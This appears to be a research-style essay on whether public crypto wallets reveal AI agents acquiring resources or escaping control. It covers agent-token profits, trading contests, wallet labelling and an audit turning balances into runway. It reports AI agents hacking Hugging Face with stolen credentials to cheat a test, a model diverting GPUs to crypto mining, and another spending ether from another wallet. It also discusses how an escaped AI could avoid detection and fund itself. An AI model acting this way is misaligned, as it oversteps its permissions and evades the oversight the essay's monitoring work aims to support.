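Payment for services is the clearest sign that an AI earned its money, and there seems to be little of it so far. Allen and colleagues write that crypto "lacks significant traction in the payments sector", and agents on x402 appear mainly as buyers. None of the ten projects surveyed by Yu and colleagues depended mainly on what its agent had earned. Four raised money through public tokens, four worked with individual users' wallets, Numerai combined a token with its own money, and Alpha Arena used its organiser's money.

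On the blockchain, a transfer of $10,000 in stablecoins looks the same whether it is a gift, a fee for a month's work or the proceeds of a theft. An analyst needs other evidence, such as an invoice or a victim's complaint, to tell which it is.

### How treasuries and token holders fared

*Paper Agents, Paper Gains* is the largest study of where the money went. Yu and colleagues began with about 1,900 crypto projects that a price tracker had tagged as AI and 182 venture-funded ones, with some overlap. They classified 1,035 as agents for investing or investment advice. For their survey, they deliberately chose a varied set of ten large projects, which they don't claim is representative.

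The profit analysis covered a partly different group, consisting of 11 project treasuries on Solana and the 925,323 wallets that had held those projects' tokens. It left out agents from Virtuals Protocol because people have to buy the protocol's VIRTUAL token before they can buy any agent's token, which makes it hard to tell which agent a holder was investing in.

They calculated profits on a first-in, first-out basis, which assumes that a wallet sells its oldest tokens first. If a wallet buys one token at $1 and another at $3, then sells one at $2, the method records a realised gain of $1. The remaining token cost $3 and is now worth $2, which is an unrealised loss of $1. The total is zero, and it would still be zero if the wallet had sold the newer token first, because

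total profit = sale proceeds + value of remaining tokens − cost of purchases

At the latest count (the end of February 2026 for holders), the treasuries were up $34.3 million and the holders were down $191.7 million. The projects' tokens had fallen 93% on average from their peaks, while Solana's own token, SOL, fell 54% from peak to trough during the study period.

About 28% of the wallets made a profit and 62% made a loss. Gains in the top 1% of profitable wallets (2,590 wallets) made up 81.4% of all gains, or $1.81 billion. That implies total gains of about $2.2 billion and total losses of about $2.4 billion, so the $191.7 million difference is fairly small compared with either total. Most of the losses are therefore matched by other holders' profits. Even if the treasuries' entire $34.3 million had come from losing holders, it would be only 1.4% of what they lost.

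Aiccelerate DAO accounts for roughly 87% of the net loss across all 11 projects. It had about 1% of the wallets, which lost $16,614 each on average, or about $166 million altogether. Holders of Truth Terminal's token were collectively up $24.1 million, and holders of Zerebro, another agent project, were up $8.4 million.

The timing of the peaks in market capitalisation is good evidence of speculation. Seven of the ten projects for which Yu and colleagues give dates peaked between 26 December 2024 and 14 January 2025. These agents had different teams and strategies, so if their prices had depended on how well each one traded, most of them would have been very unlikely to peak within the same three weeks. General enthusiasm for AI tokens explains the timing much better.

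The developers also said their agents had limited abilities. The ElizaOS team told Yu and colleagues that "LLMs cannot trade well" without human insight. The Virtuals team, whose platform had launched more than 17,000 agents by September 2025, said there were "not a ton that are advanced execution level" and that the successful ones had needed people with trading expertise. This evidence comes from a handful of interviews, but developers have reason to exaggerate their agents' autonomy, so their admissions deserve some weight.

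### What the profit figures get wrong

Truth Terminal's puzzling loss arose because the method counts gifts as purchases, a weakness Yu and colleagues acknowledge. If someone sends an agent 1 million tokens priced at 50 cents each and the price then falls to 5 cents, the formula gives a loss of $450,000, although the agent paid nothing for them.

The error can also go the other way. If the gift arrives at 5 cents and the price rises to 50 cents, the formula gives a profit of $450,000, even though the agent made no decisions. A gift of $50,000 in stablecoins adds nothing to profit, because the price doesn't change. So a treasury's profit in this study is an unreliable measure of trading skill and an even worse measure of how much the agent acquired.

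Withdrawals cause a similar problem because they count as sales, so a team that moves tokens between two of its own wallets may appear to have made a profit. This probably matters for Eliza, whose treasury Yu and colleagues describe as strongly profitable, although they report that it held only $138,957 at the end of November 2025. An unrealised gain can't be larger than the value of the remaining tokens, so unless the treasury made a large recovery afterwards, nearly all of any multimillion-dollar gain must come from tokens that had already left it. Some may have gone to buyers and some to another address. Either way, the $34.3 million figure doesn't mean that the agents' wallets hold that much.

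The holders' losses have the same weakness. One Aiccelerate wallet shows a loss of $56.7 million, which is 30% of the net loss for all 925,323 wallets. The project's market capitalisation peaked at $275 million, so even a buyer at the peak who lost everything would have needed about a fifth of all the tokens to lose that much. The wallet might belong to a reckless buyer, but it could easily be a liquidity pool, an exchange or a founder whose free allocation the formula counted as a purchase.

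The paper also gives two figures for the holders' combined gains at their peak, $2.4 billion and $3.85 billion. The abstract uses the lower figure for all holders, but the paper puts the peak for Eliza's holders alone at $2.45 billion, so perhaps the lower figure covers only Eliza and the higher one covers all 11 projects.

Yu and Sui work at Pantera Capital, a crypto investment firm, and Zhao works at Ava Labs, the company behind the Avalanche blockchain, which competes with Solana. Crypto investors generally gain from optimism about agents, so that interest probably doesn't explain the bleak results. Yu and colleagues' interpretation is friendlier to the industry. They attribute the losses to an immature market and say the platforms' underlying model is not inherently flawed.

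### Can language models trade profitably?

Contests in which every model starts with a known sum give much better evidence of trading skill than treasuries do. In October 2025 the start-up Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each to trade crypto for just over two weeks. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* reports that ChatGPT lost $6,267 and three others also lost money, while Alibaba's Qwen gained $2,232 and DeepSeek gained $489. Together the six lost about 28%. But on 27 October, a week before the end, Qwen and DeepSeek had doubled their money, and someone who checked their balances that day would probably have thought they were excellent traders.

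Nof1 then ran four contests in which eight models traded US technology stocks. According to Business Standard's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money*, the models lost about a third of the capital, and only 6 of the 32 results were profitable. Grok 4.20 produced four of those six. Nof1's founder says in ForkLog's *AI Model Grok 4.2 Triumphs in Trading Tournament* that the model made money in every contest and gained 12% on average.

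Grok's record is the most impressive in these contests, but all four seem to have covered the same two weeks, so they are not four independent successes. Its success also did not last. In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six models, including a version of Grok 4.20, $10,000 each to bet on the prediction market Kalshi. After 57 days, all six had lost between 16.0% and 30.8%. The same models lost less on Polymarket, an average of 1.1% in about a month.

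The largest test with real money involved 3,505 vaults, each run by an agent that traded memecoins with a user's ether. Users could give instructions and adjust settings but could not trade directly, according to *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (2026). *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) reports that after 21 days the median vault had a return of 0.492, meaning it had lost slightly more than half its money. Only 16.2% of the vaults made a profit.

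Trading fees partly explain these results. The platform charged 2.3% on every swap, so an agent that traded its whole balance 30 times would lose half of it even if prices never moved. The median also overstates the overall loss, since users withdrew 92% of the ether they had deposited. Either larger vaults must have done better than small ones, or a few vaults' gains must have offset many others' losses. Human input also seems to have mattered, because owners who gave concrete, numeric instructions profited far more often than was typical.

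Some papers report contrary results. *When Agents Trade* (2025) concludes that agents based on language models "can indeed trade profitably in real time", but Barton and colleagues describe its arena as a simulated market, where no real counterparty has to lose money. *Beyond Forecasting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that its agent made a real profit on Polymarket, but only $53.92 over 20 predictions.

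Profits from their agent can also be hard to credit to the language model, because the model estimates probabilities while ordinary code written by people decides which bets to place and how much to stake. Wang and colleagues replayed an archive of the agent's forecasts under different rules. Staking $10 on every forecast that looked favourable lost 10.7%, while using the full set of rules made 15.9%. Both replays used the same forecasts, so the difference in returns came from the rules in the code.

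Even a large profit over several months might only reflect a rising market. Alpha is the part of a return that market movements and common investment styles can't explain. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, ran 91 tests on past stock-market data with six models and found no statistically significant alpha in any of them. Market and style exposure accounted for a median of 78% of the return, and the models' choices did no better than random stocks from the same sectors. Two runs of the same model that differed only in their random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. An agent that happened to hold SOL through a boom could therefore have a large balance without any skill.

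Better models may change this, since most of the real-money contests used models that newer ones have already replaced. However, Barton and colleagues replayed 416 recorded trading situations with three frontier models in June 2026 and found no measurable difference in the quality of their decisions, which is some evidence against quick improvement. Public contests may also miss the best systems. Business Standard quotes Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at a hedge fund, who predicts that when such strategies start working, "you will not hear about it for a while". For now, trading skill is an unlikely explanation for a large balance in an agent's wallet.

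### Does it matter why people paid?

A sceptic can argue that an AI does not acquire resources when people speculate on a story about it. People bet large sums on racehorses, but the horses don't accumulate wealth. On this view, buyers of agent tokens in 2024 and 2025 were betting on how excited other people would become about an AI.

One can reply that an AI that gets people to send it money has gained resources, whatever their motive. A company that rents out servers will accept the money whether it came from a fan or a speculator. People who worry about loss of control have long suspected that an AI might get what it needs by persuading people, so it would be strange to dismiss a successful case because the people persuaded were foolish.

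Current models are persuasive enough for this reply to be taken seriously. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment on charitable giving with 2,888 people. Some chatted by text with Claude Opus 4.6 and some with one of 18 professional canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for Save the Children. A control group chatted with an AI about something neutral. Everyone then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to that charity. People who had talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more on average than the control group, and those who had talked to Claude gave 21.3 pence more.

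The experiment shows that an AI can get people to give away more real money, and can do so better than professionals. It is much weaker evidence that an AI could fund itself. The researchers chose a famous charity, recruited the participants and told the model what kind of argument to use. The extra donations came to about £325 across 1,528 conversations with the AI, all from money the participants had just been promised. Hackenburg and colleagues call the stakes low, and when they offered the participants a new bonus about four and a half months later, they detected no remaining effect. They also note that a persuasive AI still has to reach people through platforms that may require it to verify its identity.

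Persuading a donor is also different from attracting a speculator. The donors in the experiment got nothing back, so they had to be persuaded by the conversation alone. Someone who buys an agent's token hopes to resell it at a higher price and may not care what the agent says.

The reply seems right about motives, because the senders' reasons don't affect what the AI can buy once the money reaches a wallet it controls. But the AI must have caused the payments, and the money must reach it. The second condition excludes most of the agent-token boom, because the holders were mainly trading with each other.

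### Taking away the people, then the AI

One test of whether an AI caused an inflow is whether the money would have come without the operator, the token's creators or the market boom. Truth Terminal's tokens do badly on this test because Ayrey built the bot and held the keys, an anonymous developer created GOAT, and strangers sent the bot memecoins when almost any memecoin could find buyers.

If any of the money is evidence that the bot could attract funds by what it wrote, it is Andreessen's $50,000 grant, because he gave it after joking with the bot and before the boom in agent tokens. The grant still depended on Ayrey's project, and it is much smaller than the sums in the headlines.

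This test is too strict if used alone, because the AI may have contributed even if people were necessary. A human fund manager would also have raised very little without an employer, a product to sell and a healthy market, but we would still say that a good one contributed something.

The test also has to be run in reverse, keeping the people and the boom but removing the AI. A joke account written by a person might have attracted the same money, since Dogecoin and Shiba Inu found enormous markets without a chatbot. But GOAT lost about half its price when traders suspected that a person was writing Truth Terminal's posts, so their belief that an AI was the author was clearly part of the appeal. A person who imitated the bot well enough could therefore have raised the same money.

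Hackenburg and colleagues could separate these effects because they designed the comparison in advance. The control group showed what people would give without any persuasion, and the canvassers showed what human persuaders would achieve. The agent-token boom has no comparable control group without the AI. The closest substitute is comparing projects, and the cluster of peaks in Yu and colleagues' data suggests that the boom mattered far more than anything a particular agent did.

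An inflow would pass both tests if, for example, an agent raised $50,000 in stablecoins through thousands of private conversations, with no token for the donors to resell and no operator choosing the targets. The sum would be modest by crypto standards, but it would be far better evidence of resource acquisition than a treasury of $20 million in memecoins.

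## Would public wallets reveal an AI that had escaped control?

Nearly every wallet discussed so far was publicly linked to a name. Truth Terminal's fans shared its address, and anyone could watch Bankr carry out Grok's payments. An AI that had escaped its operator's control would probably not identify its wallet, so whether anyone noticed it would depend on how wallets get their labels, and on whether the AI needed a wallet at all.

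### How a wallet gets its label

The simplest source of a label is an announcement, in which a project posts an address and says it belongs to the agent. Nothing stops the project from posting an address it doesn't control, or from leaving out the wallet where it keeps most of its money.

Payment protocols link wallet addresses to sellers as a by-product. A service that charges through x402 has to tell customers where to send the money, so anyone who asks for the price learns the address. But the seller may be an ordinary company whose software involves no AI.

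Analytics companies extend labels by clustering. They start with an address whose owner they know and look for others that the same party seems to control, using clues such as the shared funding that some wash-trading filters check. The result is an educated guess. If nobody has identified any of an agent's addresses, clustering can group its wallets together but can't show whose they are.

The most systematic source is ERC-8004, a standard for registering AI agents on a blockchain, which went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026. Each registration creates a transferable token that represents the agent and can link to a file describing the agent and its services. A separate field gives the address where the agent receives payment. Changing that field requires a signature from the new address, so a project can't claim a stranger's rich wallet as its agent's. But the signature could come from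 either the agent or its operator. The field also defaults to the token owner's address, so an owner who never changes it labels their own wallet, including any savings in it, as the agent's.

### What the registry contains

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* covers every ERC-8004 registration on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026, a total of 173,473 agents.

| Chain | Registered agents | Registered in batches | Owned by the top 1% of wallets | No link to a description file | Valid file and a declared service |
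|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 32,343 | 48.3% | 58.5% | 53% | 3% |
| BNB Smart Chain | 90,145 | Under 0.1% | 12.1% | 9% | 4% |
| Base | 50,985 | 7.8% | 54.9% | 37% | 15% |

The last column implies that only about 12,000 registrations, or 7% of the total, both followed the standard and offered a service. Many of the rest are placeholders. On Ethereum, 446 transactions created 15,607 agents, an average of 35 per transaction, and the largest created 182. Anyone who used the registry to count AI agents would be counting mostly empty entries.

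The concentration of ownership might mean that a few operators run thousands of agents each, but some large owners are platforms that register agents on behalf of others. An account linked to the platform Nookplot received 6,975 registrations on Base and passed 6,909 of them on to separate addresses. Another project, Olas, keeps 605 registrations in one shared contract. The study connected several other large recipients to named companies through metadata and web domains, but it warns that these associations "do not establish address control". A wallet can therefore carry a company's name in public records even though nobody has shown that the company can move its funds.

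Even a correctly labeled wallet may not show most of an agent's income. On Base, the study found 669 customer reviews of agents that included a reference to an x402 payment. For 668 of them, the money had gone to a single escrow contract that an agent marketplace uses for all its sales. The contract later pays each seller at an address recorded for the job, and none of those addresses was a wallet that an agent had declared in the registry. Anyone watching only the declared wallets would have missed these payments, although the sellers were apparently not trying to hide anything.

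### Who would publish an address?

A project that sells a token or a service gains from having a famous wallet. An AI avoiding correction would have the opposite incentive, because its pursuers could use a labelled address to see what the AI can afford and whom it pays. Labelled wallets are therefore a very unrepresentative sample. Most belong to agents whose operators want attention, and the agents that matter most for loss of control are the least likely to have one.

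This weakens any reassurance from a clean search. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that some escaped AI is holding cryptocurrency, and a 2% chance that such an AI would use a labelled wallet. The observer checks every labelled wallet, with a method that never misses, and finds nothing. By Bayes' rule, the new probability is

0.10 × 0.98 / (1 − 0.10 × 0.02) ≈ 0.098

The search lowered the estimate from 10% to 9.8%. Both starting numbers are invented, but a search that covers so few of the relevant wallets can't change the estimate much, however thorough it is.

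In some cases, an escaped AI's wallet address might be public. An agent might have had a public wallet before anything went wrong, so anyone could see the money move to a new address. They would still have to work out whether the agent, its operator or a thief had moved it. An AI that wanted donations would also have to publish an address, but it could pose as a charity or a struggling artist to hide that an AI controlled the wallet.

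An escaped AI might also be careless. OpenAI's research model, which spent test ether from another wallet in June, recorded its reasoning in a log that the company could read. Early attempts to gather resources may be just as easy to spot, and more capable systems may then learn to leave fewer traces, which is a reason to start looking soon. But Uuk and colleagues caution that the most severe incidents after a model's release may be impossible to detect or to attribute to an AI, which is why they call monitoring necessary but insufficient.

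### What investigators would watch instead

*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a professional opinion on where to look. It examines how open-source intelligence, or drawing conclusions from public information, could help find AI systems outside human control. The researchers interviewed 14 specialists in fields such as AI security, nuclear non-proliferation and human rights investigations, and built two threat models.

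Bollinger and colleagues describe one threat in which an institution gives an AI agent legitimate access to its systems, and the agent gradually goes beyond its intended role. Their example is a defence ministry whose logistics agent starts to reroute supplies according to its own assessments. Such an agent needs no wallet, because the ministry already pays for its computers and has given it access to procurement. They consider this the nearer-term priority because it requires only abilities that current systems already have. If they are right, on-chain balances provide no evidence about the more pressing of the two threats.

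The other model is a power-seeking agent that escapes its developer and gathers computing power, money and labour. In the example scenario, the agent copies itself to outside servers and pays for more of them from cryptocurrency accounts funded by rewards for reporting software bugs. A wallet would matter here, and a list of seven possible indicators includes wallet activity "inconsistent with known human patterns". However, none of the 12 traces in the paper's summary table measures wallet activity.

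Part of the reason may be that the indicator is a poor one. Ordinary trading bots fit it too, so it would flag many wallets that have nothing to do with AI. An agent could also evade it by trading less often and pausing overnight. The summary table does include continuous activity at a pace no person could keep up, such as days of uninterrupted work, but gives it the lowest detection value of the 12 because it is easy to imitate. One interviewee, an expert in satellite imagery, suggested that agents might use blockchains for payments or coordination, but cautioned that analysts could overestimate what on-chain evidence reveals about a particular agent.

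Only two behavioural traces get the top rating for both feasibility and detection value. The first is user-shared transcripts of an AI disobeying, deceiving or manipulating someone. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, searched more than 183,000 public transcripts from October 2025 to March 2026 and found 698 credible scheming-related incidents. The second is output that goes far beyond what a task needs, or that applies great sophistication to something trivial. Both have an advantage over a wallet balance because they contain the worrying behaviour itself, whereas a balance records at most its financial results.

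The interviewees had most confidence in detecting an escaped agent by watching network traffic to inference providers, the companies that run large models for customers. A cybersecurity director said that a frontier-level system needs at least eight to sixteen GPUs, and some need more than seventy. Few companies offer that capacity, so an agent that depends on a frontier model has to send every step of its reasoning through one of them. This dependence is the strongest argument for ranking traffic above wallets, since an agent can manage without cryptocurrency but not without a computer to run on.

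Traffic is also a flawed signal, because legitimate developers send so much of it that volume alone means little, and the public can't see most of it. An agent running a freely downloadable model on hardware it had taken over would not need to contact a provider at all, and Bollinger and colleagues write that such a set-up would leave almost no external traces.

Their rankings are also untested. The project lasted twelve weeks, and when it was published on 23 June 2026 there was no confirmed incident to check the rankings against. They name the financial traces of AI agents as one of four areas that need dedicated research, so wallets may be missing from the table partly because they have been studied so little.

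### What recent incidents left on the blockchain

Less than three weeks later, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), from the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes a several-day hack that the agents coordinated on an unsanctioned message board. Shivam reports in *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack. The agents were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test, and some looked for the answers at Hugging Face.

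The agents acquired a lot of resources. *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports, from OpenAI's own account, that they found exposed login credentials and ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's machines. *OpenAI's rogue AI agent did more than hack Hugging Face* (Thubron) adds four accounts on four other services. The agents used one to relay traffic and another to store data, and could only read from the remaining two. They launched the main attack from computing space belonging to a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud company. *OpenAI admits its autonomous AI models also compromised credentials on other platforms* (The Decoder) also mentions free public tools, such as websites for sharing code snippets.

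Neither Avcioglu nor Thubron mentions cryptocurrency. A short news article could leave out a small payment, but the agents had little to buy because they could already use other people's computers and accounts. If both reports are complete, hundreds of AI agents attacked a major company for days while their on-chain balance was zero.

Cryptocurrency did play a part in an earlier case at Alibaba, where a team was training ROME, a model designed to carry out long tasks with software tools. *Let It Flow* (2025), the team's technical report, describes how the company's firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers. Some of it resembled cryptocurrency mining, in which computers earn new tokens by doing calculations that help run a blockchain. The team first suspected a misconfiguration or an outside intruder, but the alerts kept returning and coincided with episodes in which the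 model was using tools and running code. The model's logs showed that it had started the actions responsible.

*Let It Flow* reports that the model diverted GPUs from its own training to mining and, in another instance, opened a remote-access connection to a computer outside the company. No task called for either action. The paper describes both as "instrumental side effects" of training the model by trial and error to use tools. The mining seems to fit the theory of instrumental convergence better than anything Truth Terminal did, because the model took computing power that nobody had offered it and used it for something that could make money.

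It is not clear that the mining earned any money. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) describes it as an attempt, despite the headline, and so does The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say*. The report's account of the incident does not specify a coin, wallet or amount. If the mining did produce tokens, they may have gone to a person whose mining script ROME had reproduced, in which case ROME took the computing power but did not receive the proceeds.

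A firewall raised the alarm in the ROME case, and OpenAI's internal monitoring did so in the test-ether case. Public balances did not give the first warning in any of the three incidents, and there was apparently no balance to see in the Hugging Face attack.

Three incidents are a small and biased sample, though. All three began inside developers' own training and testing systems, where the developer paid for the computers. An agent that had to keep itself running for months would have more use for money. The sample also favours internal monitoring, because these are the cases that companies investigated and disclosed. If an AI had left traces only on a blockchain, perhaps nobody would have recognised them as an AI's, and the case would be missing from the list.

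### Resources that no wallet shows

Much of what an AI could gain never appears on a blockchain.

| Resource | What it offers an AI | Where the evidence would be |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power taken without payment | Somewhere to run, or hardware for mining | The owner's usage records and firewall |
| Stolen credentials | Whatever their owner can reach | Login records at each service |
| API credit | Prepaid use of models and other online services | The provider's billing records |
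| Bank and platform accounts | Ordinary money, customers, an audience | The bank's or platform's files |
| Human help | Physical work, identity checks, approval without scrutiny | Conversations with the person, if anybody kept them |

Most of the records in the last column are private, so an outsider needs the cooperation of whoever holds them. The main exception is blockchain data, which is public. An on-chain balance covers only the part of an AI's resources that is easiest to look up, though that ease can tempt people to treat it as the total.

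API credit and stolen credentials are particularly hard to value in dollars. A stolen login might be worthless or might open a company's entire cloud account, and its value depends on how soon the owner notices. Human help is even harder to price. Bollinger and colleagues interviewed a software engineer who expected trouble from people who stop checking an agent's work "because they got lazy". An agent whose work goes unchecked gains authority without taking anything, and the people who gave it that authority may not realise they have done so.

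Researchers who test AI models for resource acquisition therefore look at actions instead of wealth. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) had seven frontier models administer a simulated computer system, over 2,800 tasks in all. It defined the least access and the fewest resources each task required, and counted only what a model took beyond that. Its examples of resource acquisition include diverting processing time from other programs and siphoning funds to buy cloud credits. Even the second might leave no record on a blockchain, since the funds could come from a company account and the credits would sit with a cloud provider.

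After correcting for errors by the AI judges, Azarm and colleagues estimated that the models sought power in 0% to about 5% of cases. That is reassuring about spontaneous behaviour in routine work, though the tests used a simulated system rather than a real company's network. The idea of a minimum is more useful for interpreting wallets, because a balance alone doesn't show whether an agent has more than it needs. An agent with $500 has acquired nothing extra if its task requires $500, but the same balance is worth investigating if the agent needs no money.

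If an escaped agent did pay its own running costs, its wallet could still look ordinary. Bollinger and colleagues estimate that a highly active agent might generate 5 million tokens of text a day (a token here is a fragment of a word), at a cost of about $75 a day, or roughly $27,000 a year. An agent that topped up its wallet weekly would need to hold only about $525 at a time, which would not stand out in a search for large balances.

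### Tracing a suspect address backwards

The strongest argument for public wallets is that they can help investigators once there is some other reason for suspicion. Companies delete old server logs, and Bollinger and colleagues point out that nobody has established how long many of the traces in their survey last. Blockchain entries remain, so an investigator who learns of a suspect address in October can see its transactions from March, even if nobody was watching at the time.

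Suppose a hosting company discovers that an unidentified customer has been running a stolen copy of an AI model and paying in stablecoins. The paying address holds only $40, but its transaction history could be far more useful to an investigator than its balance. The history might show who first funded the address and how much it has spent. If the address has also paid two other hosting companies, there may be two more copies of the model, and the investigator would know which companies to contact.

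The ERC-8004 registry also preserves its history. By replaying its entries in sequence, *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* reconstructs which file each agent linked to and which payment address it declared at any given time. An agent's operator therefore could not erase an embarrassing address by replacing it. But the chain often stores only the link to a description file, and the researchers could retrieve the files only as they stood in May, so a description of what an agent claimed to do in February might be lost.

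Observers can also lose track of money when it passes through an exchange, because it mixes with other customers' funds and only the exchange's private records show who withdrew what. A court may be able to get those records, but the public usually can't. Some blockchains hide their transaction histories altogether. Even if tracing leads to a named person, that person might be an accomplice, a careless operator or someone whose account was stolen.

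ROME would have been a good candidate for this method. Mining software normally needs an address to send rewards to, so the training logs may well have contained one. The address's history would have shown whether any tokens arrived while the model was running. It might also have shown rewards from other machines long before ROME existed, which would suggest that the model had copied somebody else's script and would not have received the rewards itself.

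## How could a balance be turned into a usable indicator?

An auditor can correct most of the errors in a raw balance by checking several kinds of evidence in sequence. No published method covers every step from an address to a conclusion about control, so the procedure below is a synthesis, mostly of work done for other purposes.

Yu and colleagues contribute the most, with three criteria for a mature investment agent. Outsiders should be able to verify that the agent's own software executes its trades, its returns should hold up after adjustments for risk and liquidity, and the project should make clear how any gains reach investors. They had investors in mind, but an auditor worried about loss of control needs much of the same evidence.

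### From an address to a runway

The last of the audit's six steps converts money into runway, which is how long the money would pay for an agent's computing and other running costs.

| Step | What public data can show | What somebody else has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Link the address to the agent | Announcements, registry entries, payment requests | The operator's full list of addresses |
| 2. Establish effective control | The owner and signers of a smart-contract wallet | Who has copies of a key, from the operator or wallet provider |
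| 3. Replace marked value with liquidation value | Pools, trading volume, most lock-ups | Usually nothing |
| 4. Remove operator deposits and circular flows | Self-payments, shared funders, money that returns to its source | Who was behind a transfer from an exchange, from the exchange |
| 5. Check authorisation | Spending limits in a wallet's contract | The agent's instructions and logs, from the operator |
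| 6. Convert the rest into runway | List prices for computing | The agent's real usage, from the operator or hosting company |

Only the third step usually needs nothing beyond public data.

For the first step, an auditor can reasonably start with the ERC-8004 registry, but it isn't enough on its own. According to *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, an agent's entry can list its identities on other blockchains, and nobody verifies the list. The payment address also disappears from the entry when someone transfers the token that represents the agent. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* points out that one account can host several agents with different permissions, so even a correct address may not belong to a single agent.

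Yu and colleagues suggest several ways to show that an agent's software made a transfer, including signed execution records, hardware enclaves and standard logs that connect each decision to a trade. This evidence wouldn't show that only the agent could have made the transfer, so the auditor must also find out who can withdraw the money or replace the key. If the agent has only delegated permission, the amount at risk may depend little on the balance. For example, if a contract caps spending at $1,000 a day and the operator might take a week to notice a problem, about $7,000 is at risk, whether the wallet holds $50,000 or $5 million.

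The third step uses the pool formula, or Caccioli and colleagues' formula for assets with steady trading. The auditor should subtract debts here as well. One of the arrangements that Yu and colleagues recommend would let token holders redeem their tokens for a share of the treasury, so the agent couldn't count on keeping all the money.

The fourth step depends on how well the auditor can group wallets. Ling and colleagues found that it took the 112 busiest payers on Base to make up more than half of all x402 payments when wallets were counted separately, but only three when wallets were grouped by operator. When they gave the benefit of the doubt to every group backed by only one kind of evidence, the share of fictitious and internal payments fell from 85% to 72%. An audit of a single wallet could report a similar range instead of a falsely precise number.

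To check authorisation, an auditor needs to know what the agent was allowed to do at the time. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* proposes an "evidence envelope" that links each payment to the agent's mandate, its budget, the seller's identity, the price quote and proof of delivery. The firm would keep this record and show it to auditors when necessary. No common standard exists yet, so an auditor today would probably have to piece the record together from chat logs and invoices.

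For the final step, let S be the sum that remains, C the agent's monthly costs and R its monthly revenue:

runway = S / (C − R)

This applies only while costs exceed revenue, because an agent that covers its costs can run indefinitely with hardly any balance. Qu and colleagues add that an agent might be profitable only intermittently, and a modest reserve could then cover its losses in the unprofitable months.

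### A wallet that displays $5.2 million

Suppose a block explorer shows $5.2 million in a wallet that belongs to Plover, an invented agent that sells market research. The wallet holds 100 million tokens issued by Plover's project, $150,000 in stablecoins, and $50,000 in ether that unrelated customers paid in fees. The tokens have a marked value of $5 million, but selling them into their pool would bring in only $454,545. According to the transfer history, the operator sent $120,000 of the stablecoins and wallets linked to the operator sent another $20,000.

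| Holding | Displayed value | Liquidation value | After removing operator and linked money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-issued token | $5,000,000 | $454,545 | $454,545 |
| Stablecoins | $150,000 | $150,000 | $10,000 |
| Fee income in ether | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Total | $5,200,000 | $654,545 | $514,545 |

The audited sum is $514,545, about a tenth of the displayed balance. If Plover costs $10,000 a month to run and earns nothing more, that sum would last about 51 months.

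The audited sum is what Plover has obtained from unrelated people or could obtain by selling its token. It underestimates what Plover could spend if it escaped, because Plover could also pay a hosting company with the operator's $120,000. A better estimate of what it could spend is $654,545, or about 65 months.

Both figures can fall to zero, depending on who holds the key. The sum outside human control is zero if the operator alone holds it, and the full amount if only Plover can sign. An auditor who can't find out which is true should report a range from $0 to $514,545, and further study of Plover's tokens won't narrow that range.

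The tokens, the largest item, also depend on whoever supplied the pool's money. If the operator put up the pool's $500,000, selling the tokens would only give Plover the operator's own money. The operator could also withdraw that money before Plover sold anything, even without access to Plover's key. Excluding the tokens leaves $60,000, or six months.

The calculation is the same whether or not the operator authorised the income, but the interpretation of the result depends on it. The $50,000 is ordinary business income if the operator told Plover to sell research and keep the fees. If Plover was supposed to give the research away, the same amount is a reason to stop it and read its logs.

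### What a month of computing costs

The $10,000 a month is invented but close to a real price. According to xpay, which makes payment tools for AI agents, DeepInfra rented out an H100, a common AI chip, for $1.79 an hour in May 2026. At that price, eight of them cost about $10,450 a month. Eight is the low end of what a frontier-level system needs, a cybersecurity director told Bollinger and colleagues.

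An agent can cost far less to run if it rents access to a smaller model. DeepInfra charged $0.21 per million tokens of text read by DeepSeek V3.1, a 2025 model, and $0.79 per million tokens it wrote. At the higher price, the 5 million tokens that Bollinger and colleagues expect a very active agent to use each day would cost less than $4, compared with their estimate of $75. Qu and colleagues cite a report from another developer, MiniMax, that its M2.5 model can run for about $1 an hour.

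| What Plover runs on | Monthly cost | Runway from $514,545 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1, 5 million tokens a day | $120 | Over 350 years |
| MiniMax M2.5, all day | $730 | 59 years |
| 8 H100 chips | $10,450 | 49 months |
| 16 H100 chips | $20,900 | 25 months |
| 70 H100 chips | $91,500 | Under 6 months |

These costs cover only computing. The 350-year figure is not a realistic forecast, because prices and models will change long before then, but the spread shows that a runway figure means very little without a description of what the agent runs on. The number of copies matters just as much, since a sum that would run one copy for 51 months would run 51 copies for one month.

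Runway also assumes that somebody will sell to the agent. According to xpay, DeepInfra offers no way to buy anonymously. Qu and colleagues name services, such as OpenRouter, that accept cryptocurrency for access to models, and x402 is supposed to make such purchases easier. In April 2026, ForkLog reported that Coinbase had added a payment scheme called Upto, which charges agents for the computing they actually use.

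Hardly anyone seemed to be using Upto by June. Ling and colleagues found 259 listings for it in Coinbase's catalogue, but 185 of them came from one address that had never made a transaction. The 11 addresses that advertised the scheme had earned a total of $1,040.63, including payments under the older fixed-price scheme. Only 474 of the catalogue's 910 hosts responded with a live request for payment. Upto was about ten weeks old at the time, so these numbers may have improved a lot since. For now, a runway calculated from list prices is better treated as an upper limit for an agent that has to pay in crypto without identifying itself.

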